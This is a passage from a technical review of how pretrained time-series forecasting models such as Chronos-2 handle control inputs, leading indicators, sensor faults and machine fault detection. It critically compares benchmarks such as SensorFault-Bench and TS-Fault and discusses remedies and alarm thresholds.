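On physical equipment the error went the other way. Bai used a small wind tunnel and a light tunnel, both built for research on causality. Software changes their settings at random, so the true effect of each setting is known. When the planned load on the wind tunnel's intake changed, the pretrained models' pressure forecasts moved only 0.2 to 0.5 times as far as the real pressure. For the current in a red LED and a colour sensor, the ratio was 0.6 to 0.8. The models largely failed to use the control settings in their forecasts. Their responses hardly changed when two settings happened to drift together within a window, so on this equipment the models were neither picking up a false effect from the correlation nor correcting for it.

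Won (2026), in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, found much the same on engineering systems. Chronos-2 picked up how a system responds over time, but its forecast response was too weak and had the wrong shape. Two other models couldn't represent a delayed response at all through their default covariate inputs, because these relate the target at each moment only to the covariate at that same moment. They can't capture, for example, how the temperature in a tank keeps rising for some time after the heater comes on.

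Ordinary plant records may not be enough to show which error a model is making. On public data from an electricity transformer, regression implied that more load cools the oil, while Chronos-2 implied that it slightly warms it. The second answer fits the physics better, but Bai found too little variation in the records to validate either as a causal effect.

### Leading indicators that go unused

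SimpleTimeBench, the test suite that Ghoroghchian, Stein and colleagues built for *Foundations without Fundamentals*, isolates the error of ignoring a useful signal. It generates 28 types of simple signal: four trends, six regular cycles, three cycles that change over time, nine kinds of pure noise and six random processes such as random walks. Each series has 208 readings of history and 48 to forecast. In the most telling version, the model also receives a leading indicator, an exact copy of the target running 48 steps ahead, so the indicator's last 48 readings are the values the model must forecast.

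The test covered Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto. Without the indicator, Chronos-2 forecast the easiest signals well. Its error was about 1% of the error from always forecasting the past average on straight lines, and 3 to 4% on sawtooth and square waves. It did worse when the pattern itself was changing. On a wave whose frequency keeps shifting, it was slightly less accurate than the past average. On exponential growth, the true signal changed 1.9 times as much per step as the forecast.

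All three models' forecasts also leaned towards the past average. On trends and cycles, the forecast fell on the same side of the true value as the past average in 69% of cases for Chronos-2, 66% for Toto and 80% for Moirai, compared with about 50% for an unbiased forecaster. If a machine's wear were accelerating, this bias would make the warning late.

The leading indicator made almost no difference. On random walks, it lowered Chronos-2's error from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last reading, although simply copying the indicator would have brought the error to zero. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues supplied the target's future values as a known covariate with no time shift, Chronos-2 reproduced them almost perfectly. So the model can follow a channel that lines up with the target in time, but it rarely detects one that runs ahead. This may be partly because Chronos-2 mixes channels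 only at the same time position.

The indicator seemed to raise Moirai's and Toto's random-walk error to about five times that of repeating the last reading, but this result is doubtful. On one type of signal, the two models had identical errors of 1.04, 2.07 and 2.25 across the three versions of the test, and on several others their errors nearly matched. Two differently built networks are unlikely to fail by the same amounts, so it is more likely that the test had a fault in how it passed the channels to the models or scored them.

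Chronos-2 can learn to use a leading indicator through fine-tuning, at least in part. After training on noise and random processes with indicators, its error on random walks fell to 0.77 times the error from repeating the last reading, and it might have fallen further with more training. The same training made forecasts 14% worse on one type of noise and 3% worse on isolated spikes. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained the model on all 28 types together, the typical error fell by only 1.4%, and the model still made little use of the indicators. The researchers suspect a limit in the architecture, but one model and one training recipe are thin evidence for that. Still, the result suggests that a single round of fine-tuning may not fix everything.

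The real sensor data came from two gauges on the Delaware River, one at Montague and the other about 100 miles downstream at Trenton. A surge at Montague reaches Trenton roughly 14 hours later, so the Montague readings are nearly enough to forecast Trenton 14 hours ahead. Ghoroghchian and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters trained on data from the same river. Adding the Montague readings cut DLinear's error by 24% and Chronos-2's by 6%.

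With the upstream gauge, however, DLinear's average error was only slightly lower than Chronos-2's (6.69 against 6.74 on a scaled measure), because Chronos-2 had been well ahead without it. DLinear's mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 25% lower. The plots show that this is because DLinear's forecast rose with the upstream signal at the highest peak, while Chronos-2's stayed low and late. This result comes from a single river over six months, but an upstream pressure sensor in a pipeline gives the same kind of warning, and the peaks matter most there too.

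### Copying from the window

If the models make little use of other channels, much of their skill must come from the target's own past. Zhang and Gilpin (2025) argue in *Context parroting* that the models often copy that past. Their copying algorithm, which contains no physics and needs no training, takes the last few readings, finds the most similar earlier stretch in the window, and repeats what came next.

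With windows of 512 readings, copying was more accurate on average than Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.0, Time-MoE and Moirai-2.0 on 135 simulated chaotic systems, whose motion follows exact equations but never quite repeats. It also had the lowest error on measurements from 28 coupled electronic circuits, at 0.083 compared with 0.111 for Chronos and 0.196 for TimesFM-2.0. On simulated turbulence, Moirai-2.0 and Time-MoE were slightly more accurate than copying.

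These results show that the models failed to use some of the useful information in the window, but not that every model was copying. The direct evidence of copying comes from the original Chronos, whose forecasts sometimes visibly repeat an earlier stretch. Even Chronos beat the algorithm on short windows, probably by continuing local trends. VisionTS, the image model that did best on Huawei's cloud data, is another clear case of copying. Forecasts from TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt tended instead to flatten towards the average.

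Copying is a reasonable strategy for a machine that repeats itself, but it needs more history as behaviour becomes more complex. Zhang and Gilpin found that the one-step error of copying shrinks roughly as L^(−1/d), where L is the window length and d is the fractal dimension of the motion, a measure of how many independent ways the system can vary. Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as much history, or four times for d = 2 and 32 times for d = 5.

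Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 tested models on inputs outside the range covered by the window. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) took series from simulators of power grids, water networks, data centres and road traffic, and added known effects of settings such as demand. When a future event repeated a past one, every method was 48 to 85% better than repeating the last reading. When the settings went beyond their past range, this advantage fell to between −7% and 50%. The pretrained models, including the recent TimesFM-3, held up better than simple regression, so they do more than look up past cases. Forecasts also improved when the window contained more past events.

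*CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) found higher errors with unfamiliar inputs in 52 of 54 comparisons across six models. Most of its datasets are medical, but one covers flow at German river gauges, where every model's error grew as the upstream flow moved further outside its past range. The error may have grown partly because extreme flows are hard for any method to forecast.

### Causal and physics-based training

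Thumm, Anthony and Chen (2026) point out in *DoTime* that Chronos-2's synthetic training data already include series from random networks of causes and effects. But the data only show those systems running undisturbed. In *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models*, Thumm and Chen (2026) built a generator that simulates each system twice, once undisturbed and once with a variable forced to a new value, so that a model can learn the difference.

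Thumm and colleagues then trained pairs of equally large networks, one with forced series and the other without. When a known common cause confounded the effect, the network trained with forced series got the effect's direction right 78% of the time, against 63% for the other. The advantage averaged about nine percentage points over three causal structures and persisted when they repeated the training with different random seeds. It disappeared on two sets of systems whose dynamics differed from the training data. On the main public test set, a network of this kind was right 66% of the time, while forecasting the average of past readings was right 67% of the time.

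One of these networks, which had never trained on real data, also forecast a fan speed in a research wind tunnel with 48% less error than repeating the last reading. It did so by predicting nearly the same speed every time, and its forecasts had no correlation with the actual speeds across trials.

Retraining an existing model takes less computation. Bai trained Chronos-2 for a few minutes on 3,000 synthetic series in which the control varied independently. This closed about 80% of the gap but raised the average error on a standard set of hourly forecasts by 47%. A gentler version, which mixed in series like those from the original pretraining, closed 52 to 61% of the gap and reduced accuracy by only 1 to 3%. Its forecasts still showed an effect of 0.41 where there was none, about as much as ordinary regression. On the wind tunnel's intake it still responded only about half as strongly as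 it should, and on the light tunnel it now responded too strongly. Won also strengthened Chronos-2's responses by briefly fine-tuning it on synthetic systems, but on most measured plants the fine-tuned model was less accurate than classical control-engineering methods.

Pretraining on physical dynamics has had mixed results. In Zhang and Gilpin's tests, DynaMix, a network trained on simulated chaotic systems, reproduced their long-run behaviour better than most general models but worse than the copying algorithm. On the electronic circuits, its error was 0.425, the highest of all the models and five times that of copying, so training on one family of equations did not teach it how an unfamiliar device works.

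Changing the data may help as much as changing the model. In Bai's simulations, Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TabPFN-TS came within about 20% of the true effect without retraining when the control had varied independently. A plant can create such a history by adding small, known test changes to its settings where this is safe. But such a history is not always enough, since the models still responded too weakly in the wind tunnel, where the settings had varied at random throughout. An engineer who wants to know a valve's effect should therefore estimate it from the test changes with classical methods, and check the pretrained model's answer against that estimate before using the model to choose a setting.

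## What happens to their forecasts when a sensor fails?

The forecast usually follows the false readings, because nothing in the model's input marks them as false. The loss of accuracy depends on the fault, the data and, most of all, how researchers build the test. In one benchmark from 2026, the worst of eight faults raised Chronos-2's average squared error by 16 to 91%, depending on the dataset. In another, which distorted the readings far more, the errors of Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai rose several hundredfold on average.

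A sensor fault makes the measurements wrong without changing how the machine runs. A worn bearing runs hotter and its thermometer records the heat, whereas a broken thermometer changes only the readings. At best, the model makes the same forecast it would have made from correct readings.

### Eight common faults

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) introduces SensorFault-Bench, a test suite built from eight faults that recur in studies of sensors and industrial data. Four distort values, two distort timing, and two remove information.

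| Fault | Effect on the readings | Strongest version in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | a constant error in every reading | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | swings look smaller than they are | a quarter of their true size |
| Noise | random scatter | one standard deviation |
| Spike | a single wild reading | 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretching | changes look slower than they are | five times slower, over half the window |
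| Time compression | changes look faster than they are | ten times faster, over half the window |
| Stuck sensor | the last valid reading repeats | nearly the whole window |
| Missing data | all channels drop out together, and software repeats their last values | half the window |

The standard deviations are those of each channel in the training data. Field studies informed some of the limits; the aerospace literature, for example, reports constant errors of 1.2 to 60% of the nominal value. Windmann and colleagues chose the limits for the timing faults simply as stress levels. They also use "drift" differently from its usual meaning in plants, which is an error that grows slowly.

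A timing fault can stretch a sensor's readings over time. Stretching by a factor of two turns the readings 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 into 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, so a rise looks half as steep as it was. If a bearing is overheating, the model will probably forecast the overheating too late.

Sensors that share a part can also fail together. Windmann and colleagues give the example of a buoy whose low battery disturbed all its temperature sensors at once.

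### How a stuck reading reaches the forecast

Suppose the context window holds eight readings from a pump's bearing, which alternates between 58 and 62 °C as the load cycles. The mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 2, so after scaling the readings alternate between −1 and 1. Now suppose the thermometer froze at the fourth reading:

58, 62, 58, 62, 62, 62, 62, 62.

The mean rises to 61 and the standard deviation falls to 1.73. After scaling, the frozen readings become 0.58 and the two ordinary lows become −1.73. Chronos-2's second step, the inverse hyperbolic sine, turns these into 0.55 and −1.32. The fault therefore changes even the scaled values of readings taken before the sensor failed.

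These readings look like those from a machine that cycled twice and then settled at a steady load, for which a forecast of about 62 °C is reasonable. If the real bearing keeps cycling, the forecast is 4 °C too high half of the time. If the bearing starts to overheat, the forecast and the sensor reading both stay near 62 °C, so the residual stays near zero and an alarm based on it never sounds.

When the sensor has been stuck for the whole window, the standard deviation is zero, so the software has to substitute another number to keep the scaling formula from dividing by zero. At the end, it multiplies the network's output by the same number. If that number is tiny, all 21 quantiles come out at about 62 °C, so a stuck sensor can produce the narrowest forecast range of all.

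A gap in the data is easier to handle, because Chronos-2's mask marks it as missing. The mask marks a stuck reading as real.

Two other faults carry over into the forecast because scaling removes a signal's absolute level and the size of its swings from the network's input, then restores both in the forecast. If a sensor reads 3 °C too high, the forecast is 3 °C too high, and if the sensor records only half of each swing, the forecast swings half as far as it should. Training cannot teach the network to correct these faults from that channel alone, because its input is identical with and without them. Correcting them would require using a contradiction with another channel, and in the causal tests these models made only weak use of other channels.

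### Chronos-2 under the eight faults

Windmann and colleagues tested seven forecasters on four sets of hourly data, covering air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine at Penmanshiel, an electricity transformer (ETTh1) and road traffic around San Francisco. Five were networks trained on each dataset, one was Chronos-2 used zero-shot, and one was a naive baseline that copied past readings. Each received 96 hours of history.

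For each dataset, the researchers sampled 10,000 test windows and applied one fault at a time to the history. The fault's severity was a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Higher severity made the fault stronger and also spread it to more channels, up to half of them, while gaps always hit every channel. The recorded future stayed as it was. The measure of harm is

degradation = MSE with the fault / MSE without it,

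where MSE is the mean squared error. A degradation of 2 means that the fault doubled the error. Windmann and colleagues averaged over severity and then reported each model's worst fault.

| Dataset and target | Naive, clean | Best model, clean | Chronos-2, clean | Best model, worst fault | Chronos-2, worst fault | Chronos-2 degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing: fine particles, 6 hours ahead | 0.353 | 0.281 | 0.349 | 0.352 | 0.429 | 1.23 |
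| Wind turbine: power, 6 hours ahead | 0.389 | 0.336 | 0.401 | 0.368 | 0.466 | 1.16 |
| ETTh1: all 7 channels, 96 hours ahead | 0.634 | 0.431 | 0.496 | 0.548 | 0.718 | 1.45 |
| Traffic: all 862 sensors, 96 hours ahead | 1.270 | 0.453 | 0.602 | 0.728 | 1.150 | 1.91 |

On clean wind-turbine data, Chronos-2 was slightly less accurate than repeating the last power reading. This is probably partly because it received only 96 readings, about 1% of what it accepts, while the tests in which pretrained models beat trained ones mostly provided weeks of data. Under sensor faults, Chronos-2 had a lower error than the last-value forecast (0.466 against 0.514), because noise especially harms a forecast that relies on a single reading.

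Its degradation was the second lowest of the seven models on the turbine and in Beijing, but the highest on ETTh1 and Traffic, where the worst fault was a stuck sensor. On Traffic, it was the third most accurate model with clean data and the second least accurate at its worst fault. Only about a quarter of the sensors froze in an average Traffic test, so if the forecasts for the other sensors hardly changed, the squared error on the frozen ones must have risen four- to fivefold.

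Windmann and colleagues suggest that a flat stretch removes the recent movement a forecast depends on, and that a zero-shot model must infer from context whether the process is steady or the sensor has failed. Scaling each window separately may add to the problem. PatchTST, a transformer that scales its input this way, had the second-highest degradation on both datasets. When the researchers added this scaling, known as RevIN, to the other four trained networks, average degradation rose on all four datasets. On Traffic it rose by 0.27, less than half the gap between Chronos-2 (1.91) and ModernTCN (1.27), a convolutional network without such scaling. Neither experiment isolates the cause of Chronos-2's degradation.

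The ranking also depends on what the models forecast. When Windmann and colleagues had them forecast only the transformer's oil temperature, 96 hours ahead, Chronos-2's degradation was 1.69, the second lowest of the seven. The naive forecast had the highest, at 1.97. Here most faults hit channels other than the target, and a model that makes little use of those channels degrades little when they fail. This could also explain Chronos-2's good result on the turbine, where all faults except gaps left the power reading untouched in about three quarters of the tests.

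The degradation also depends on how severe the faults are. When the researchers made mild faults more likely than strong ones, Chronos-2's degradation on Traffic fell from 1.91 to 1.38, practically the same as PatchTST's. On this benchmark, then, Chronos-2 degrades badly when the sensor it has to forecast freezes for a long time, but the results don't support a general claim that the model is fragile.

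### Which remedies helped

Windmann and colleagues also applied seven remedies to the trained networks. The table shows the average change in degradation for five of them in the main run, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Remedy | Beijing | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
| Random noise in training | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
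| Training on related faults | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| Combining several models | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
| Scaling each window (RevIN) | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |

In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each training input to raise the error, and the network learns from the altered version. Adversarial training and training with random noise helped most on the Beijing and turbine datasets, where distorted values caused most of the degradation. Neither method prepared the networks for the long flat stretches that were the main problem on the Traffic dataset. Random noise also raised the error on clean Beijing data by 0.026. Combining models did little to reduce degradation but lowered the error on clean data for all four datasets, so it is a sensible default where computing time allows.

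RevIN lowered the clean error on ETTh1 and Traffic but made the networks more sensitive to faults on both, so choosing a remedy by clean accuracy is risky. The two remedies missing from the table were no better. A loss function that gives large errors less weight raised degradation on the turbine by 0.144, and averaging forecasts over noisy copies of the input changed almost nothing.

Training on related faults is the most direct remedy. The networks trained on faults such as gradual drift and lost data packets, but not on any of the eight test faults. The gain on Traffic came mainly from PatchTST, whose degradation fell by 0.174, while two of the other four networks got slightly worse. PatchTST is the trained network most like Chronos-2, since both cut the series into patches and scale each window. Fault training might therefore help Chronos-2, but Windmann and colleagues did not apply any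 remedy to it.

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), a study of robots, also suggests that such training carries over only partly. The researchers trained a robot-control model with black frames in place of some camera images. When the camera filming the scene froze instead of going black, the training raised the robot's success rate from 2.7% to 53.0%. When the camera on its wrist froze, the training raised the rate from zero to only 30.0%.

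Windmann and colleagues trained and tuned PatchTST three times on the Beijing data with different random seeds. The clean errors were nearly the same, at 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330, but the degradation was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. The second version overreacted to single spikes, which tests on clean data would not have shown. An easier precaution is to add artificial faults to the validation data and choose the version that performs best on it. When the researchers selected models this way, the gain from fault training grew from 0.039 to 0.090 on the Beijing data and from 0.025 to 0.065 on Traffic.

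Another option is to give the network a mask that separates real readings from filled-in ones. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026) does this for a surgical force sensor with eight channels on four optical fibres. Training removes channels singly and in pairs, because one broken fibre disables two channels. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) looks for a change to the forecaster's architecture that would restore the accuracy lost when detectors fail.

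Chronos-2 already accepts a mask that marks values as missing, but SensorFault-Bench didn't use it. The software filled gaps with the last valid reading, and the model received these values as real data. A plant could do better by masking known gaps, along with readings from any sensor that repeats one value for longer than the process plausibly could. It would first have to detect the stuck sensor, and a pump at standstill also produces flat readings. Windmann and colleagues propose testing whether such a mask helps but have not done so.

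### A harsher test

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on six datasets of transformer readings, electricity use and weather. The three pretrained models, Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, were used zero-shot. Each model received 336 past readings and forecast the next 96. The researchers built four kinds of fault at five levels of difficulty. They used 20 pairs of clean and faulted windows for each combination of dataset, fault and difficulty, or 2,400 pairs in all.

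The first kind of fault is a brief event, such as a spike, that also appears at the wrong time. In the second, several channels seem to react to a shared event, but with the wrong delay, strength or direction. In the third, the researchers gave the recent history a new trend, level and cycle, and removed blocks of readings around the change. The fourth starts with one faulty sensor, whose error spreads to other channels and causes further gaps.

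The test used a score to place faults in stretches near a change in behaviour, a peak or a trough, stretches with a lot of movement, and stretches whose removal most altered a reference model's forecast. This makes it harsher than a test with faults at random times.

The first two kinds did little harm, raising no model's median error by more than 18%. The other two caused all 884 cases in which a model's error rose at least tenfold.

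| Model | Clean MSE | MSE with faults | Average ratio | Robustness rank, by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 | 7 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 | 18 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 | 21 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 | 17 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 | 3 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 | 10 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 | 2 |
| Last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 | 4 |

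Zhao and colleagues conclude that models that are more accurate on clean data tend to be more fragile (the rank correlation between accuracy and robustness is −0.544), and that pretrained models are both the most accurate and the most fragile. They suggest that these models rely on patterns learned in pretraining, such as smooth and regular cycles, and cannot recover when a fault breaks those patterns.

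### Are pretrained models really the most fragile?

The last row of the table is a reason for doubt, because the error from repeating the last reading rose 106-fold even though this method involves no pretraining or learned behaviour. Its MSE of 129.5 means the last reading was typically about 11 standard deviations from the true future values, assuming the errors are in standardised units, as is usual for these datasets. For a bearing whose temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C, that would be about 23 °C. By comparison, the largest constant error in SensorFault-Bench is 0.75 standard deviations.

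These errors are so large because Zhao and colleagues altered the history but kept the original future as the correct answer. Suppose a bearing runs at 60 °C and the test changes its last few hours into a climb to 90 °C. The correct answer is still 60 °C, so repeating the last reading is wrong by 30 degrees, continuing the climb to 95 °C is wrong by 35, and forecasting the long-run average of 60 °C is exactly right. If the bearing really had climbed and then reached 95 °C, the same three forecasts would be wrong by 5, 0 and 35 degrees. The test therefore penalises a model for following its input, even though an operator would want it to do so when a machine is really overheating.

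This is a fair test for a sensor that falsely reports a rise. It is less convincing for the third kind of fault, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a real change in the process, such as a power grid entering emergency operation, because the grid's future readings would change too. Windmann and colleagues left process changes out of SensorFault-Bench for this reason, since only a simulator could supply those changed readings.

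Forecasts from LSTM and GRU, both recurrent networks, barely changed. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the way these networks smooth their input over time. A simpler reason may be that standard versions keep their internal values between −1 and 1, so unless the software rescales each window, their forecasts stay within a fixed range however extreme the input becomes. This limit helps when the sensor reports a false climb, but it makes forecasts less accurate when the climb is real. On clean data, the two networks' errors were 32 to 42% higher than TimesFM's.

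The 555-fold figure for TimesFM is an average of six ratios, one per dataset. The ratio on the electricity data was 2,090, and without that dataset the average would be 248. Much of the apparent fragility in this measure comes from accuracy on clean data, because the measure divides the error with faults by the clean error. On the electricity data, TimesFM's error with faults was only 25% higher than the last-value forecast's, but its clean error was about a twentieth as large, so its ratio was 2,090 while the last-value forecast's was 85.

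The correlation of −0.544 has the same weakness, because it is based on ranking robustness by the relative rise in error. If two models have the same error under faults, the one with the lower clean error ranks as less robust. Ranking the 21 models by their average error under faults instead gives a correlation with clean accuracy of 0.05, which is practically zero. Clean accuracy therefore does not predict accuracy under these faults, but this does not show that the more accurate model is the worse choice.

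iTransformer, which is trained on each dataset, is the least robust model by median rise in error, the measure used for the robustness ranks. That ranking is also shaky, because half of the tests used the two mild kinds of fault and half used the two severe kinds. The median therefore falls near the boundary between them and is a poor measure of either. Within the severe kinds, however, the three pretrained models had the largest median increases in error.

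Of the three pretrained models, only TimesFM was among the most accurate on clean data by mean squared error, ranking second. Chronos ranked 11th and Moirai 13th, while N-BEATS, an older network trained on each dataset, ranked first. TimesFM and Chronos did better by mean absolute error, ranking first and fifth.

The three pretrained models had the highest errors of all 21 under faults, 18 to 28% above the last-value forecast. At the mildest difficulty, TimesFM and the last-value forecast had nearly equal errors, at 12.3 and 12.2. At the hardest, TimesFM's error was 21% higher, as one would expect of a model that continues a false trend instead of repeating its last value. Pretraining did not protect these models against false readings in their input, but the test doesn't establish whether it made them worse.

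### From benchmarks to the plant's own faults

Both benchmarks include the ETTh1 electricity transformer data with a 96-hour horizon, which allows a rough comparison. In SensorFault-Bench, the worst fault multiplied the error by 1.06 for GRU, 1.25 for the linear model DLinear, 1.31 for PatchTST and 1.45 for Chronos-2. In TS-Fault, the average ratios for the trained models were 1.1 for GRU, 150 for DLinear and 190 for PatchTST, and the ratio for the original Chronos was 371. The models rank in the same order in both benchmarks, but the ratios for all except GRU are more than 100 times larger in TS-Fault. The increase in error therefore depends mostly on how the researchers built the faults, so neither set of ratios is a reliable estimate of a plant's own risk.

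The ranking of the models deserves more trust, as does the finding that accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to performance under faults. On Traffic, PatchTST was the most accurate model with clean data, but ModernTCN had the lowest worst-fault error. On ETTh1, GRU was the least sensitive model in SensorFault-Bench and second only to LSTM in TS-Fault. However, its clean forecasts in SensorFault-Bench were worse than copying the previous day. On the wind turbine, GRU's clean error was within 3% of the best, and its error under faults was the lowest. This contradicts Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that no model is both accurate and robust, at least for milder faults.

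Neither team used faults from a plant's records. Zhao and colleagues designed their faults to resemble documented failures and left field tests to future work. Windmann and colleagues warn that their scores shouldn't be used to certify safety or set operating limits, because the severity scale does not reflect how often faults occur and the tests leave out combined faults. All of the data come at intervals of ten minutes or more, so the results are weak evidence about vibration sensors.

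The next step is to replay recorded faults, but the engineer also needs a second measurement of the true value, for example from a neighbouring sensor that still worked. When a thermometer stays stuck, the later readings used to score the forecast are stuck too. A model that forecasts a flat line then scores almost perfectly, whatever the bearing's true temperature was.

If there are no recorded faults to test on, the engineer can insert realistic ones into clean records. For example, if the maintenance log shows that thermometers on one line usually freeze one at a time, for two to ten hours, the test should include such faults. The SensorFault-Bench software lets users set the strength of each fault, the share of channels it affects and how often each severity occurs. The test should also use the window length planned for operation. A ten-hour freeze fills a tenth of a 96-hour window but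 only about 0.1% of a window of 8,192 hourly readings. In either window, it may cover the most recent hours, which usually matter most to the forecast.

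## Can they detect a failing machine?

Pretrained models don't reliably detect failing machines when a plant uses them as supplied. In most published tests, they detected faults no better than simple formulas or small networks trained on healthy data from the same kind of machine. They did better on drilling data and in a study of remaining life, where researchers added a small network, trained on past failures, on top of Chronos-2. Detection is difficult partly because a model that adapts quickly to new readings also adapts to a fault. Unlike readings from a faulty sensor, the new readings from a failing machine are correct and should trigger an alarm.

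### From readings to an alarm

The most common method uses the size of the residual as the anomaly score, so a bearing with a forecast of 60 °C and a reading of 66 °C scores 6. *Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Industrial Signals* (Baranov, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2026) also describes a version that compares the areas under the measured and forecast curves over a few readings, so that one noisy reading counts for less. Both versions rely on faults being harder to forecast than normal behaviour.

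Reconstruction works on readings the model has already received. An autoencoder, for example, compresses a stretch of data into a few numbers and rebuilds the stretch from them. If it was trained only on healthy data, it should rebuild healthy readings well and faulty ones badly, so the mean squared difference between the original and the copy can serve as the score. MOMENT, an open foundation model, learned in pretraining to fill in hidden patches, and engineers can score its reconstructions the same way.

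A third method, from *Leveraging Intermediate Representations of Time Series Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (Han and Lee, 2025), stores embeddings of normal data from a middle layer and scores new data by the distance between its embeddings and the stored ones. It beat a broad range of detectors on the UCR Anomaly Archive, a collection of 250 single-channel series. To keep up with gradual change, the method also adds unfamiliar embeddings from incoming data to the store. On a machine that wears slowly, this could add embeddings of the fault to the store of normal data.

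Every method then needs a threshold. A common choice is the 95th percentile of the scores on healthy data, so 5% of healthy scores exceed it. At one score a minute, or 1,440 a day, a healthy machine produces about 72 false alarms a day. Neighbouring scores tend to be similar, so an operator would probably see fewer, longer alarms, but these would still be unmanageable in a plant with a hundred pumps.

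Raising the threshold to the 99.9th percentile cuts false alarms to 1.4 a day, but the detector then misses more faults, and the engineer needs thousands of scores from a healthy machine to estimate such a high percentile. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) converts a model's forecast errors into a score that can be read directly as a false-alarm rate. An operator who accepts one false alarm in 1,000 scores can therefore set the threshold at 0.001.

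Some systems recalculate the threshold as they run. The system Baranov and colleagues describe sets it to the mean of the errors in a moving window plus a multiple of their standard deviation. If a fault makes the errors grow slowly enough, the threshold rises with them.

### Measuring a detector

Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real faults, and recall is the share of faults that set off an alarm. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low when either is low. All three depend on the alarm threshold.

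AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty stretch of data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision as the threshold drops to catch more of the faults. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of stretches that are faulty.

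The difference between AUROC and AUPRC matters when faults are rare. Suppose a pump's record contains 10,000 stretches, of which 10 are faulty, and a detector flags nine of the ten along with 5% of the healthy ones. Its AUROC would typically be above 0.9, but it would also raise about 500 false alarms, giving a precision of 1.8%. AUROC doesn't reflect this low precision because it doesn't depend on the ratio of healthy to faulty stretches, whereas AUPRC drops sharply.

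### How a fault goes unnoticed

A silent failure is a wrong output that neither the model nor its monitoring flags. In fault detection, this can happen because the forecast follows the readings. Suppose a reading drifts upward by 0.01 standard deviations of its healthy fluctuation per step, and each one-step forecast follows the latest reading. The drift adds only 0.01 standard deviations to each forecast error, far less than ordinary noise. Yet after 1,000 steps, or just under 17 hours at one reading a minute, the reading is 10 standard deviations above its healthy level.

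Forecasting further ahead helps reveal the drift only if the forecast does not continue it. A flat forecast made 100 steps earlier would be wrong by one standard deviation, but a model that extrapolates the trend would again be nearly right. Extrapolation is useful when software compares the forecast with a fixed limit, as Siemens' Senseye does, because the forecast reaches the limit before the bearing's readings do. Comparing readings with a fixed healthy average also reveals the drift, since after 300 steps, or five hours, the reading is three standard deviations above that average.

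Most models discard the absolute level, so even a large change disappears from their input once the whole window lies at the new level. *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (Ahmed, Krompaß and colleagues, 2025) lists the scaling that several models use. The table applies this scaling to two short windows of bearing temperatures.

| Model | Scaling | 44, 45, 46 °C | 94, 95, 96 °C |
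|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, Moirai, Toto, MOMENT | subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Original Chronos | divide by the mean absolute value | 0.978, 1, 1.022 | 0.989, 1, 1.011 |
| Mantis | as in the first row, plus the mean and standard deviation of each patch | −1.22, 0, 1.22, with a mean of 45 | −1.22, 0, 1.22, with a mean of 95 |

*MOMENT* (2024) reports that its model cannot distinguish two series that differ only by a vertical shift. The original Chronos keeps the size of fluctuations relative to the level, but not the level itself, so 88, 90, 92 and 44, 45, 46 would become the same input. Mantis, a model for classifying series, does keep the level. According to *Leveraging Generic Time Series Foundation Models for EEG Classification* (2025), it computes the mean and standard deviation of each patch from the unscaled readings.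 The newer version in *MantisV2* (2026) also encodes the mean and standard deviation of each patch. Mantis produces embeddings rather than forecasts, so a plant would still have to train a classifier on them.

Developers have a good reason to scale each window. When Ahmed and colleagues pretrained small versions of four models with different kinds of scaling, scaling by the window's mean and standard deviation cut the zero-shot forecast error by 89% compared with no scaling. This scaling makes a model usable on unfamiliar equipment, but it also removes information that a fault detector needs.

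In *Complexity- and Statistics-Guided Anomaly Detection in Time Series Foundation Models*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) propose putting the mean and variance back into the reconstruction, which requires no retraining. They also found that pretrained models can reconstruct abnormal data about as accurately as normal data, especially when slow movements dominate the signal. For such cases, they combine the pretrained model with a statistical one, weighting the two by how difficult the data are for the pretrained model. Together, the two changes beat both deep-learning and statistical detectors on 40 benchmark datasets.

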